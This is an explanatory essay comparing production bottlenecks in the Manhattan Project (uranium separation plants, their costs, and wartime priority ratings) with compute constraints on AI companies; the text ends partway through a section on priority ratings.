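# Production bottlenecks in strategic technology programmes, from uranium enrichment to AI

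## What is a bottleneck, and what do an atomic bomb and an AI model each require?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, is the standard example of a technology whose pace depended more on factories than on physics. By the end of 1941, review committees in Britain and the United States had concluded that a uranium bomb would very probably work if someone could produce enough bomb material. Producing it took most of the project's money and, by the usual account, most of its time. In *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, the physicist Mark Chadwick (2021) writes that producing enough material was the project's greatest challenge and that designing the weapon was somewhat easier, at least for the uranium version.

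Much writing on artificial intelligence now applies the same idea to the leading AI companies. On this view, they have plenty of things to try but not enough chips, buildings and electricity to try them. The broader claim is that production capacity, rather than scientific insight, set the pace of the famous programmes of the past and does the same for AI today. If this is right, a government can speed up its own programme by building more factories and slow a rival's by denying it equipment. If missing knowledge sets the pace, both policies are much less effective.

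### Bottlenecks, capacity and ideas

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits how fast a programme can move, so adding more of any other input helps little. It is a capacity limit when the scarce input is plant, equipment, materials, power or trained labour, and an idea limit when nobody yet knows what to build or how to make it work.

A programme also needs political commitment, because a government may know roughly what to build and have the industry to build it, but still not decide to. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the American programme spent about $15 million in its first three years, under a badly run committee, and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after the government made the bomb a priority.

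The cleanest case of a bottleneck is one where inputs combine in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. If each unit of output needs an amount *a* of input A and an amount *b* of input B, then

output = min(A/a, B/b)

where "min" means the smaller of the two. Take an invented programme in which every finished device needs 50 kilograms of a special metal and 10 months of skilled labour. This year it has 100 kilograms of metal and 80 months of labour. The metal is enough for two devices and the labour for eight, so the programme makes two. Doubling the labour to 160 months changes nothing: still two. Now go back to 80 months and multiply the metal by five, to 500 kilograms. Output rises to eight and stops there, because the metal would stretch to ten devices and the labour will not. Five times the metal has bought four times the devices, and the shortage has moved.

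Lead time, the time between ordering a plant or component and being able to use it, determines how long such a shortage lasts. If the manager of the invented programme orders a second metal plant today and it takes two years to build, output stays at two devices a year for those two years, however much the manager spends.

New ideas change the values of the small letters in the formula. Finding a way to make the device from 25 kilograms of metal raises this year's output as much as doubling the supply. A capacity limit therefore always depends on current methods, and a programme that looks short of metal may instead need a better design. This has happened with both atomic bombs and AI models.

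### What a bomb needs

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms with the same chemistry but slightly different weights. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split, a process called fission. The split releases energy and, on average, about 2.5 new neutrons, according to Nagamiya (2026), in *The Atomic Bomb*. If more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of fissions multiplies with each generation, producing a growing chain reaction.

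Most of the difficulty lies in sustaining the chain reaction. Henry Smyth wrote the US government's public account of the project in 1945, and his chapter *Statement Of The Problem* describes four competing outcomes for a neutron. It can escape from the material, be absorbed by a uranium nucleus without splitting it, be absorbed by an impurity, or cause a fission. Neutrons escape through the surface but cause fission throughout the volume, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of them. The critical mass is the amount of material at which fission produces just enough neutrons to replace those lost, and below it a chain reaction cannot sustain itself.

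For a bare sphere, the Los Alamos physicists used a formula for the critical radius that fits on one line:

critical radius = (π/√3) × √(λ_F × λ_T / (ν − 1)) × f

Here λ_F is the average distance a neutron travels before it causes a fission (about 17 centimetres in uranium-235), λ_T is roughly the distance it travels before a collision deflects it (about 4 centimetres), ν is the number of neutrons per fission, and f is a correction factor. With modern data, Chadwick finds that the formula overestimates the radius by 6%. Because mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, it overestimates the mass by about 20%, giving 55 kilograms compared with 46 from a full computer simulation. A 46-kilogram sphere of uranium is smaller than a football. The critical mass of plutonium-239 is about 10 kilograms.

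Nobody knew those numbers at the start. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated a critical mass of 0.6 kilograms because they had assumed far too high a chance of fission. In 1941 a British committee thought 9 kilograms most likely and 43 the pessimistic case, while an American committee put the range at 2 to 100. The planners did not know *a* in the output formula to within a factor of ten. It also depended on the bomb's design, because surrounding the core with material that reflects escaping neutrons back cuts the amount required to a little less than half.

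A bomb cannot use natural uranium because the uranium-238 in it slows fast neutrons and absorbs many of the slowed ones. A nuclear reactor can use it with the help of a moderator, a light material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons to speeds at which they readily split uranium-235. Smyth explained in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that this would not work for a weapon, because slow neutrons take so long to act that the explosion would be feeble, and because a reactor is ordinarily far too big to move. A bomb instead needs nearly pure fissile material, meaning material that can sustain a chain reaction, which can be produced in two ways.

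One is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 above its natural 0.7%. The isotopes are chemically identical, so chemistry can't separate them, and their weights differ by little more than 1%. In 1940, nobody had separated isotopes on a large scale except those of hydrogen, one of which weighs twice as much as the other. Producing 46 kilograms of uranium-235 would also take at least six tonnes of natural uranium, even if the plant wasted none.

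The other route uses uranium-238, the unwanted isotope. In a running reactor, some uranium-238 nuclei absorb a neutron and then decay, by way of neptunium, into plutonium-239. Plutonium is a different element, so chemical processes can separate it from the uranium. This route requires a reactor, very pure graphite or heavy water, and a plant that can handle intensely radioactive material.

A nuclear explosion needs at least a critical mass of material, so the scientists could not test a bomb on a small scale. The Smyth Report gives this as a reason for the unusual emphasis on theoretical work at Los Alamos. The shortage of material delayed experiments as well as weapons. The laboratory opened in March 1943, but its first metal spheres of uranium-235 arrived in October 1944 and the larger ones in April 1945, so for most of the war its physicists designed bombs from calculations and measurements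 on minute samples.

### What an AI model needs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Skilled people have to supply and combine all three. Compute comes from AI accelerators, which are chips designed for the calculations of AI models. Companies install thousands of them in data centres, with the power supply, cooling and networking to run them as one machine. Nvidia's H100, one such accelerator, has become a common unit for measuring compute.

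These machines are used to train AI models and to run them. In training, a model learns from large amounts of data by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. A long first phase, pre-training, is followed by a shorter one, post-training, which refines the result. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or perform a task. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the computing capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, drawing 1.9 gigawatts of power, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years before. Over 2025, roughly half of the company's compute went to inference and half to research and development.

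Most of the research half pays for work other than the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's roughly $5 billion in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, artificial training data, and models that were never released. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a somewhat larger share of the actual computing, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

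Even so, these companies use most of their research compute to find out what works. This makes it harder to separate capacity from ideas, because an AI laboratory short of chips can run fewer experiments and will therefore find fewer ideas. A shortage of metal also limited experiments at Los Alamos, but the metal there was mainly meant for the bomb.

New ideas also change how much compute a given result requires. Around September 2024, researchers learned to get much more out of post-training, using methods that produced so-called reasoning models. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which it assumes cost around $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model could reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The final training run became about ten times cheaper, but total development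 costs may not have fallen, because spending on experiments rose.

AI also has nothing like a critical mass. A given bomb design needs a fixed amount of uranium, and half that amount produces no explosion. With half the compute, developers still get a model, though a weaker one, and Sastry and colleagues note that general performance improves fairly predictably as developers add more. How much compute is enough therefore depends on what somebody wants the system to do.

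### Insight, grind and the routes to a bomb

Ord places the work behind the bomb on a continuum from "insight" to "grind". Insight is sudden progress by highly talented individuals, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress made with large amounts of money or less skilled labour. This distinction is similar to the one between idea limits and capacity limits, but it describes tasks, and a task can be pure insight without delaying the programme.

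He also drew a diagram of everything the bomb required, in which some parts are all necessary and others are alternatives. Stripped of its finer branches, it looks like this:

- **Basic concepts:** fission and the chain reaction.
- **Major political commitment.**
- **Bomb development,** by at least one of:
  - a uranium-235 bomb, which needs the idea of using fast neutrons, natural uranium, a working method of isotope separation (with several to choose from), and a gun-type bomb that fires one piece of uranium at another;
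  - a plutonium bomb, which needs the idea itself, an efficient reactor layout, a graphite or heavy-water reactor, chemical separation, and an implosion bomb that squeezes the plutonium from all sides.

Ord's diagram leaves out the order of the steps, and he graded their difficulty by his own judgement, based on how long they took and how many national programmes failed at them. Still, it helps explain timing, because a programme has to wait for the slowest of the parts it needs, but only for the fastest of any alternatives it can afford to pursue together. Germany lost one alternative when its physicists measured graphite wrongly and rejected it as a moderator. This left them dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. A historian looking only at German stocks would record a shortage of heavy water and miss the bad measurement behind it.

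A shortage of scientists is hard to classify. It is a capacity limit by the definition above, but its effects look very much like those of a shortage of ideas, and money could barely relieve it. On Ord's figures, all the scientific work came to only 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, but no country could have trained or recruited many more first-rate physicists in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the end of the war.

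### How to tell which limit was binding

Spending is the easiest evidence of a bottleneck to find, and the weakest. Separating uranium took more than half of the project's budget, but that doesn't show whether it was late. The uranium-235 route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs, yet the United States dropped the two types of bomb on Japan three days apart. Ord suspects this was partly coincidence and partly management, because the project's leaders had a very large budget and could put extra resources into whichever branch was falling behind. A programme run this way will spend most on the delays that money can fix.

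Lost time is better evidence. An analyst needs to establish which input arrived last and how much sooner the programme would have finished if that input had come earlier. The time saved is usually less than the whole delay, because another shortage may have held the programme up for almost as long, as in the invented example of metal and labour.

The best evidence about bottlenecks comes from cases in which a programme obtained an input without having to produce it, as the Soviet bomb programme did with both knowledge and uranium. Soviet spies supplied thousands of pages of American and British secrets, which by common estimates brought the bomb forward by one or two years. The Soviet Union also captured uranium in defeated Germany, which, according to the head of the programme, Igor Kurchatov, advanced its first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. Both figures are rough, and besides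 solving technical problems, the knowledge proved that a bomb could work, which persuaded the Soviet leadership to spend more on one. Even so, the two cases make it hard to argue that either knowledge or material was the only limit.

AI companies behind the leaders also get ideas without having to discover them, from publications, from rumour, and by training their own models on the output of better ones. If experiments serve mostly to discover what works, these followers should be able to skip many of them and devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax's share, 22.6%, fits this pattern, but Z.ai's, 12.3%, is close to OpenAI's and does not. They considered the evidence inconclusive because it covered only three companies and had wide margins of error.

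## Why did separating uranium take more than half of the Manhattan Project's money?

By the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1.89 billion on the atomic bomb. Just over $1 billion of that went to three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated uranium-235 from uranium-238. Each plant used a different method that nobody had run on an industrial scale before. The physics of the isotopes made separation an enormous job, and wartime urgency led the project's leaders to fund more than one way of doing it.

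### Sorting atoms that barely differ

Every method of separation has to exploit the small difference in weight between the isotopes. In gaseous diffusion, engineers turn the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a gas whose molecules each contain one uranium atom and six fluorine atoms, and pump it against a barrier full of microscopic holes. Lighter molecules move slightly faster on average, so slightly more of them get through. All natural fluorine atoms weigh the same, which means that the two kinds of molecule differ only by their uranium. They weigh 349 and 352 units. The rate at which a gas passes through tiny holes is inversely proportional to the square root of its molecular weight, so the best that one stage can do is

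separation factor = √(352/349) ≈ 1.0043

Gas that enters a stage with 1,000 atoms of uranium-235 for every 140,000 of uranium-238 leaves it with, at most, 1,004. To get anywhere, engineers join stages into a cascade, each feeding the next, and every stage multiplies the proportion by 1.0043 again. In natural uranium, at 0.711%, the proportion of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is about 0.00716. At 80%, enough for a weapon, it is 4, which is 559 times higher. The least number of stages is therefore

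ln(559) / ln(1.0043) ≈ 1,470

The figure of 1,470 stages is a minimum, because a cascade with only that many would have to send all its enriched gas back for another pass and could never deliver any. An efficient working cascade needs about twice as many, and real barriers fall short of the ideal separation factor, which raises the number further. After tests on a small pilot cascade, the researchers at Columbia University in New York expected to need about 4,600 stages to reach 90% enrichment.

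Counting stages still understates the job, because the ones at the bottom handle far more gas than the ones at the top. Suppose that a plant makes 1 kilogram of 80% uranium and throws away its leftovers, known as tails, when they still contain 0.3% uranium-235. It has to take in 194 kilograms of natural uranium and discard 193. Engineers measure the effort as separative work, which depends only on the quantities and concentrations going in and coming out, and not on the method. They first give each kilogram of material a value according to its concentration *x*:

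V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The value is zero for an even mixture and rises as the material approaches purity in either isotope. Separative work is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in. For the kilogram of 80% uranium it is

0.8 (product) + 1,113.4 (tails) − 944.2 (natural uranium) = 170 units

The job can be split between a lower plant that raises natural uranium to 4% and an upper plant that takes the 4% material to 80%, sending its leftovers back once they have fallen to the natural concentration. The lower plant has to make 24 kilograms of 4% uranium, which takes 127 units of work, while the upper plant needs only 43. So about three quarters of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 4%, even though that happens at stage 410 of 1,470. (If the upper plant strips its own leftovers down to 0.3%, the lower plant's share is two thirds.) Most of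 the effort goes into removing uranium-238, and most of that removal happens early. Each kilogram of uranium-235 is contained in about 140 kilograms of natural uranium, but in only 25 kilograms of 4% uranium.

Producing 50 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80% would take about 8,500 units of separative work and 9.7 tonnes of natural uranium, close to the 10 tonnes per bomb that Ord gives. By the same arithmetic, a method too crude to reach 80% can still do most of the separative work needed to get there, a fact the project was slow to use.

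### Y-12, the electromagnetic plant

The electromagnetic method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field inside a vacuum tank. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. Physicists already used this method to analyse tiny samples in mass spectrometers, but it looked hopeless for producing uranium in quantity. According to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a history published by the US Department of Energy, a single spectrometer of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235. At that rate, producing the 100 grams a day that planners later wanted would have taken nearly a billion spectrometers.

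Many physicists also doubted that anyone could scale the method up. A stronger beam carries more charged atoms, and like charges repel, so a beam strong enough to be useful ought to spread out and mix the isotopes together again. Physics Today's *The Uranium Bomb, the Calutron, and the Space-Charge Problem* describes how the government's uranium committee arranged projects at Princeton and Berkeley to find out whether this could be overcome. Electrons in the thin gas left in the tank turned out to largely prevent the spreading, because they drifted towards the centre of the beam, where their negative charge offset its positive charge.

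Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, converted one of his particle accelerators into a separator and named the new tanks calutrons, after the University of California. The plan for Oak Ridge needed 2,000 beam sources, with their collectors, to produce 100 grams a day. Each source would yield a twentieth of a gram a day, about half a million times the rate of the 1940 spectrometer.

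Stone & Webster, a Boston engineering firm, built the plant, code-named Y-12, and the Tennessee Eastman Corporation ran it. Westinghouse, General Electric, Allis-Chalmers and Chapman Valve supplied the equipment. In January 1943 Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, told the contractors that the first "racetrack" had to be running by 1 July. A racetrack was an oval of magnets 122 feet long with 96 vacuum tanks in the gaps. Stone & Webster broke ground in February, but the tank design was not final until March, when the planners also added another step. The large "Alpha" racetracks would do the initial enrichment, and smaller "Beta" racetracks would enrich their product again.

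To save time, Groves had skipped the pilot plant that a chemical company would normally have built first, so Y-12's early faults appeared in the full-size plant. Between October and mid-December 1943, the vacuum tanks of the first racetrack leaked, the magnets pulled them out of line, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnet coils. Groves shut the racetrack down on 15 December and had the coils sent back to Allis-Chalmers for cleaning. The second racetrack started in January 1944 and did little better. By the end of February it had produced about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12% uranium-235. The first four Alpha racetracks did not run together until April, four months late. The first Beta building opened in March, but it separated the isotopes so badly that engineers had to redesign it.

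Meanwhile, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed kept rising. In late 1942 Robert Oppenheimer's group of theorists at Berkeley concluded that a bomb needed about twice as much as they had thought six months earlier. In July 1943 Oppenheimer, by then running Los Alamos, warned that it would need three times more than earlier estimates. Groves responded by doubling the size of Y-12. Some of the plant's cost therefore came from correcting the physicists' low estimates of the critical mass. Better estimates would not have made the plant cheaper, but Groves would have ordered the larger plant sooner and might have had the uranium sooner.

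The finished site had nine Alpha and eight Beta racetracks. The Department of Energy's *Y-12 Electromagnetic Separation Plant* confirms that all the uranium-235 in the Hiroshima bomb came from Y-12's Beta racetracks. Gaseous diffusion proved more efficient after the war, and by the end of 1946 the government had dismantled all of the Alphas and six of the Betas. It had spent $478 million on the plant by the end of 1945 and used most of the racetracks for less than three years.

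### K-25 and the missing barrier

Gaseous diffusion looked like the sounder choice in 1940. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant* explains that the theory was straightforward, the process ran continuously instead of in batches, and less seemed likely to go wrong mechanically. But everything in the plant had to work with uranium hexafluoride, which corrodes most metals and reacts with moisture. Even a small air leak would let in water vapour, and the resulting solid would clog the barriers. The department's *Gaseous Diffusion* explains that a plant making 1 kilogram of uranium-235 a day would need acres of barrier and thousands of stages, all sealed against leaks.

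Industry solved much of this by ordinary engineering. Nickel resists the gas, but the barriers sat in large tanks, and making these from solid nickel would have used up the national stockpile. The carmaker Chrysler learned to plate the tanks with nickel instead, using a thousandth as much of the metal, and devoted an entire Detroit factory to the work. The process also needed pumps that could move a heavy, corrosive gas without leaking. Several pump makers declined to attempt them before Allis-Chalmers agreed to build a factory for them while the design was still uncertain.

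The barrier itself was much harder to make. It needed millions of holes per square inch, too small to see with an ordinary microscope, and it had to resist corrosion and clogging and withstand the pressure. At the end of 1942 the Columbia group had not yet separated any uranium-235, and there was serious doubt whether anyone could make enough reliable barrier before the war ended. The project went ahead anyway. Kellex, a company that the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg set up for the purpose, agreed to design the plant under a contract that, unusually, did not require it to guarantee success. Construction of the plant, K-25, began in June 1943. J. A. Jones Construction put up the buildings, and Union Carbide was to operate the plant.

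The leading barrier at that point was a fine but brittle nickel mesh developed by the chemist Edward Adler and Edward Norris, an interior decorator who had invented a similar mesh for a spray gun. In August 1943 Groves told the project's steering committee that K-25 would probably never enrich uranium beyond 50%, and the engineers removed the upper part of the cascade from the plans. Clarence Johnson, an engineer at Kellogg, took the Columbia researchers' improvements to the mesh and applied them to a different barrier, which a Union Carbide subsidiary was making from nickel powder. Groves paid for work on both until January 1944, when he chose Johnson's. Only 5% of the first samples were good enough. By April two pilot plants were getting 45%, and the first section of K-25 was ready for test runs, but there were no barriers to put in it. The Nuclear Museum says that the plant was a third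 complete before anyone had solved the barrier problem.

This huge construction project was limited by a missing idea. Nobody knew how to make the barrier, and the floor space, pumps and nickel plating were useless until somebody did. Groves could not order the discovery, but money helped indirectly. He could pay several organisations to try different approaches at once, and he could order so much barrier that he could throw most of it away.

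K-25 cost $512 million, more than any other site in the project, but it could not produce the highly enriched uranium it was designed for until 1946, after the war had ended. The March 1943 specification was for a kilogram a day of uranium enriched to 90%. Under the August 1944 schedule, enrichment was to reach 0.9% by the start of 1945, 5% by June and 15% by August, with 36% at some later date. In 1945, K-25's product went to Y-12 for final enrichment.

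### S-50 and the decision to run the plants in series

The cheapest of the three plants used the simplest method, thermal diffusion. Liquid uranium hexafluoride fills the narrow space between two vertical pipes, one inside the other. Steam heats the inner pipe and water cools the outer one. The lighter isotope tends to gather near the hot wall, where the rising liquid carries it to the top of the column. The method needs no barriers or magnets, but it uses a great deal of steam and cannot enrich uranium to weapons grade.

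Philip Abelson, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, had been studying liquid thermal diffusion since 1940. The bomb project's reviewers looked at his work several times between then and early 1943, and each time concluded that the method would take too long to contribute much and could not replace gaseous diffusion. Both judgements were reasonable, but the reviewers assumed that a single method had to do all the enrichment. The organisation of the project made this mistake harder to notice. President Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the bomb effort, and Groves was not following Abelson's progress when Oppenheimer wrote to him about it in late April 1944.

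Oppenheimer suggested using Abelson's slightly enriched uranium as feed for Y-12. A calutron handles a limited number of atoms an hour, whatever their isotope, so feed with a fifth more uranium-235 gives roughly a fifth more output. Groves gave the H. K. Ferguson Company of Cleveland ninety days from 27 September to bring S-50, a plant of 2,142 columns, into operation. Abelson's plant at the Philadelphia Naval Yard had 100. The steam for S-50 came from K-25's power station, which was almost complete and had little other demand for its steam. S-50 cost $16 million in total.

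By 1945 the three plants worked in series. S-50 enriched natural uranium slightly, K-25 enriched it further, and Y-12 took it to weapons grade. Ord credits this arrangement with a large gain in efficiency, since each process worked best at a different level of enrichment. But it also forced engineers to redo recent work. The planners had expected K-25 to supply uranium rich enough for Y-12's Beta racetracks. When it became clear that the product would be much weaker, it had to go through the Alpha racetracks first, and engineers had to rework tanks, doors and liners they had only just installed.

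It is uncertain how much time the project could have saved by thinking of this earlier. Abelson's method existed on paper in 1940, and S-50 was quick to build once Groves wanted it. But the K-25 power station did not start its first boiler until April 1944. An S-50 built in 1943 would therefore have needed its own boilers, which were scarce then, and it would have had nothing to feed until the first Alpha racetrack ran.

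### Where the money went

Brookings, a research institute in Washington, lists the project's spending by site to the end of 1945. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) divides each sum between plant and operations. The original accounts do not define those terms, but he takes "plant" to mean construction and other one-off costs.

| Site or item | Cost ($ million) | Share of total | Part spent on plant |
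|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, gaseous diffusion | 512 | 27% | 89% |
| Y-12, electromagnetic | 478 | 25% | 63% |
| S-50, thermal diffusion | 16 | 1% | 68% |
| Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities | 156 | 8% | 65% |
| Clinton Laboratories, Oak Ridge (pilot plutonium plant) | 27 | 1% | 44% |
| Hanford (plutonium production) | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
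| Research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| **Total** | **1,890** | | **73%** |

The three separation plants made up 53% of the Manhattan Project's total cost. Oak Ridge as a whole made up 63%, which also includes headquarters, shared utilities and a pilot plant for plutonium. Some accounts use the Oak Ridge share as the cost of separating isotopes. This overstates the cost of separation by up to ten percentage points, depending on how much of the shared cost belongs to the separation plants.

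Ord puts Oak Ridge's share at 60% instead of 63%. He uses the same accounts but adds to the total $76 million that the Army Air Forces spent on modifying bombers and training crews. This is probably a mistake. Brookings gives the $76 million on a page headed "All figures in constant 1996 dollars", and a reply in the comments under Wellerstein's article also describes it as 1996 money. In wartime dollars it would be less than $7 million, and Oak Ridge's share would still round to 63%.

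The last column of the table reflects differences between the two big plants. Construction took 89% of the money for K-25, partly because the plant did so little before the war ended. Y-12 took large crews to run, almost 22,000 people at the peak in August 1945, and its operating costs of $177 million were more than three times K-25's.

### Wrong estimates and the price of parallel methods

None of the early planners expected uranium separation to cost so much. The MAUD Committee, the British panel whose July 1941 report persuaded American officials that a bomb was practical, recommended gaseous diffusion and estimated that a plant would cost about $20 million. An American committee raised the estimate to between $50 million and $100 million that November. In December 1942 Roosevelt approved a programme for which his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had itemised $500 million, including plutonium.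 K-25 alone cost more than 25 times the MAUD estimate and did not reach weapons grade during the war. The three plants that together produced the uranium for one bomb cost about 50 times the MAUD estimate.

The committees underestimated the job because nobody could price a barrier that did not yet exist, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb was still uncertain, and the British had assumed that one method would be enough. The committees had the principle right, and any of them could have done the stage calculations.

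On 23 May 1942, Vannevar Bush's advisers considered four ways of making bomb material: gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method, the centrifuge, and plutonium from a reactor. They could not tell which would work best, money was available, and losing a year might mean losing the war, so they recommended pushing all four towards full production. In November the project dropped the centrifuge, whose test models kept shaking themselves apart, and agreed to build the others at full scale without pilot plants.

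The methods failed in different ways, so they did not simply duplicate one another. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior manager of the programme, pointed out that gaseous diffusion would deliver nothing until the whole plant was running. Calutrons could start producing as the contractors installed them. That made the electromagnetic method the only uranium route with a chance of a bomb in 1944, even though Ord ranks it as the most expensive per unit of enrichment. A review committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer, had put gaseous diffusion first that autumn and wanted only a small electromagnetic plant. If Groves had built Y-12 on that scale, the Hiroshima bomb would almost certainly have come much later.

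Other confident advice was just as bad. The MAUD report had dismissed plutonium, the electromagnetic method and thermal diffusion, all of which the project eventually used. In 1942 the American committee considered relying entirely on Lawrence's electromagnetic method, but Conant talked it out of this. By the summer of 1944 even the British had given up on gaseous diffusion, the method they had championed. A year later K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, was supplying Y-12 with feed.

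Running both large uranium plants roughly doubled the separation bill, from about half a billion dollars to a billion. Not all of the extra money was wasted, since the plants ended up working together, and Y-12 would have had to be bigger or slower without K-25's feed. The project spent much less, $27 million, on heavy water plants, mostly as insurance in case graphite failed in the Hanford reactors. The graphite did not fail, and the project never used the heavy water on a large scale.

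### Cost and delay

Wellerstein notes that about 80% of the money went on plants to produce fissile material and only 4% on Los Alamos, and he suggests that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. He quotes Oppenheimer telling Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." This is hard to dispute as a description of what the project consisted of, but it doesn't settle whether the separation plants determined when the United States had a bomb.

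Delays in separating uranium very probably held up the uranium bomb. The gun-type design was comparatively easy, and Los Alamos was still receiving its first large pieces of uranium-235 in April 1945. If the Y-12 separation plant had met its original schedule, the bomb could have been ready earlier.

Uranium separation was the most expensive part of the project, but it was not the bottleneck for the first bomb. The device that the United States tested on 16 July 1945 used plutonium from Hanford, as did the bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August. If Y-12, K-25 and S-50 had all failed, the country would still have tested a device in July and had a bomb to drop in August. Nobody could have relied on that beforehand. In 1944 the prospects for plutonium were so uncertain that Lawrence argued that Y-12 offered the only possible way to a bomb by 1945.

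Within the uranium programme, too, the largest expenses were a poor guide to the causes of delay. Y-12 lost months to dirty oil, bad welds and leaking tanks, none of them a large expense. The barrier held up a plant worth half a billion dollars. S-50, which accounted for less than 1% of the total cost, had to wait until Oppenheimer drew Groves's attention to the Navy's work in April 1944.

Extra money also helped less as the war went on. When Groves met the Oak Ridge contractors on 4 July 1944, K-25 was still in trouble. He had practically unlimited funds, but he left the completed racetracks as they were because there was no time to change them. Money might have saved more time three years earlier, when the project was spending very little. The government's first outlay on uranium research, in February 1940, was $6,000. Lawrence received $400,000 in December 1941 to continue the electromagnetic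 work, and Y-12 eventually cost more than a thousand times that.

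## Where did the project find metal, power and workers during the war?

Groves had almost unlimited money, but money alone was not enough to get pumps or copper in wartime America. War production rose from 2% of the country's output in 1939 to 40% in 1943, according to figures quoted in *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. Many of the factories that could make what the project needed already had more military orders than they could fill. The government decided which orders factories filled first, and Groves had to secure priority for his without telling the factories what he was building.

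### Why ratings stopped working

The government's main tool was the preference rating, or priority rating, a grade attached to each military contract. Factories had to fill higher-rated orders first, and contractors could pass their rating on to their suppliers. A company building a generator for a warship could use the ship's rating to get a forging, and the forge could use it to get steel.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Raw Materials Distribution* explains how these ratings lost their force. As war work filled the factories, a low rating, which had once meant late delivery, came to mean no delivery. Some users with low ratings were essential. Railways, for example, could not put off repairs for years. Everyone therefore pressed for a higher rating, and officials kept giving way. They split the A-1 grade into A-1-a, A-1-b and so on, and when too many orders held those ratings, they added AA-1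 and AA-2 above them.

Adding grades could not solve the problem, because ratings ranked orders without limiting their total quantity. Suppose the copper mills can ship 100 tons this month and hold AA-1 orders for 150. The rating puts all 150 tons ahead of the AA-2 orders but doesn't determine which 50 tons to leave out. A new top grade for the most urgent 30 tons would help only until other buyers obtained it too.

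In 1942 officials tried to fill the gaps in their figures by having companies report their needs, and received about 30,000 reports a quarter. But many companies did not know what their products were for. In one case officials traced, the order for raw material was the sixty-fourth subcontract in its chain.

The Controlled Materials Plan, which took full effect in July 1943, rationed steel, copper and aluminium directly. Every quarter the Army, the Navy and other "claimant agencies" forecast how much they would need. The War Production Board, the civilian agency that controlled industry, divided the expected supply among them. If the Board calculated correctly, it could no longer promise more metal than was available. Each agency shared its allotment among its contractors, who passed portions on to their own suppliers.

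Priority ratings remained in use because an allotment of steel did not secure a place in a valve maker's production schedule. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943) treated priorities, allotments and factory schedules as tools that had to work together. For the bomb project, finished components were usually harder to get than metal. Its engineers kept changing designs during construction, so its forecasts of steel and copper needs were often wrong. It repeatedly requested emergency allotments and returned surpluses at the end of the quarter. Even so, the Manhattan District, the army organisation that ran the project, recorded in its internal history (1947) that it always got the allotments it needed.

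### From AA-3 to AAA

The project started with an ordinary priority rating, which rose in steps. Some increases applied to everything it bought, and others only to single items it could not otherwise get in time.

| Date | Rating | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| July 1942 | AA-3 | Everything |
| September 1942 | AAA | Single items |
| February 1943 | AA-1 and AA-2X | Single items |
| March 1943 | AA-2X | Everything |
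| July 1944 | AA-1 | Everything |

In 1942 the project had an AA-3 priority rating, the same as other war construction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for programmes such as landing craft, aircraft, synthetic rubber and high-octane petrol, and had barred construction projects from using them. The modest rating had the advantage of attracting no attention, but it was often too low to get equipment on time. In September 1942 Groves therefore obtained authority to use AAA, the highest rating in the system, for individual orders. James Conant, in a 1965 interview published by the Nuclear Museum, called getting the AAA rating one of the project's turning points.

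The September order left a gap because it excluded AA-1 and AA-2. Early in 1943 the project wanted about $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but more than 80% of the orders at the five plants involved already carried AA-1. The company could not schedule the work under an AA-3 rating, while AAA would put it ahead of all other orders, including military ones that could not easily wait. Groves told his superiors that he expected at least $20 million of similar orders within three or four months, for which AA-3 would be too low and AAA too high. They let him use AA-1 and AA-2X for such orders, provided he always used the lowest rating that would work.

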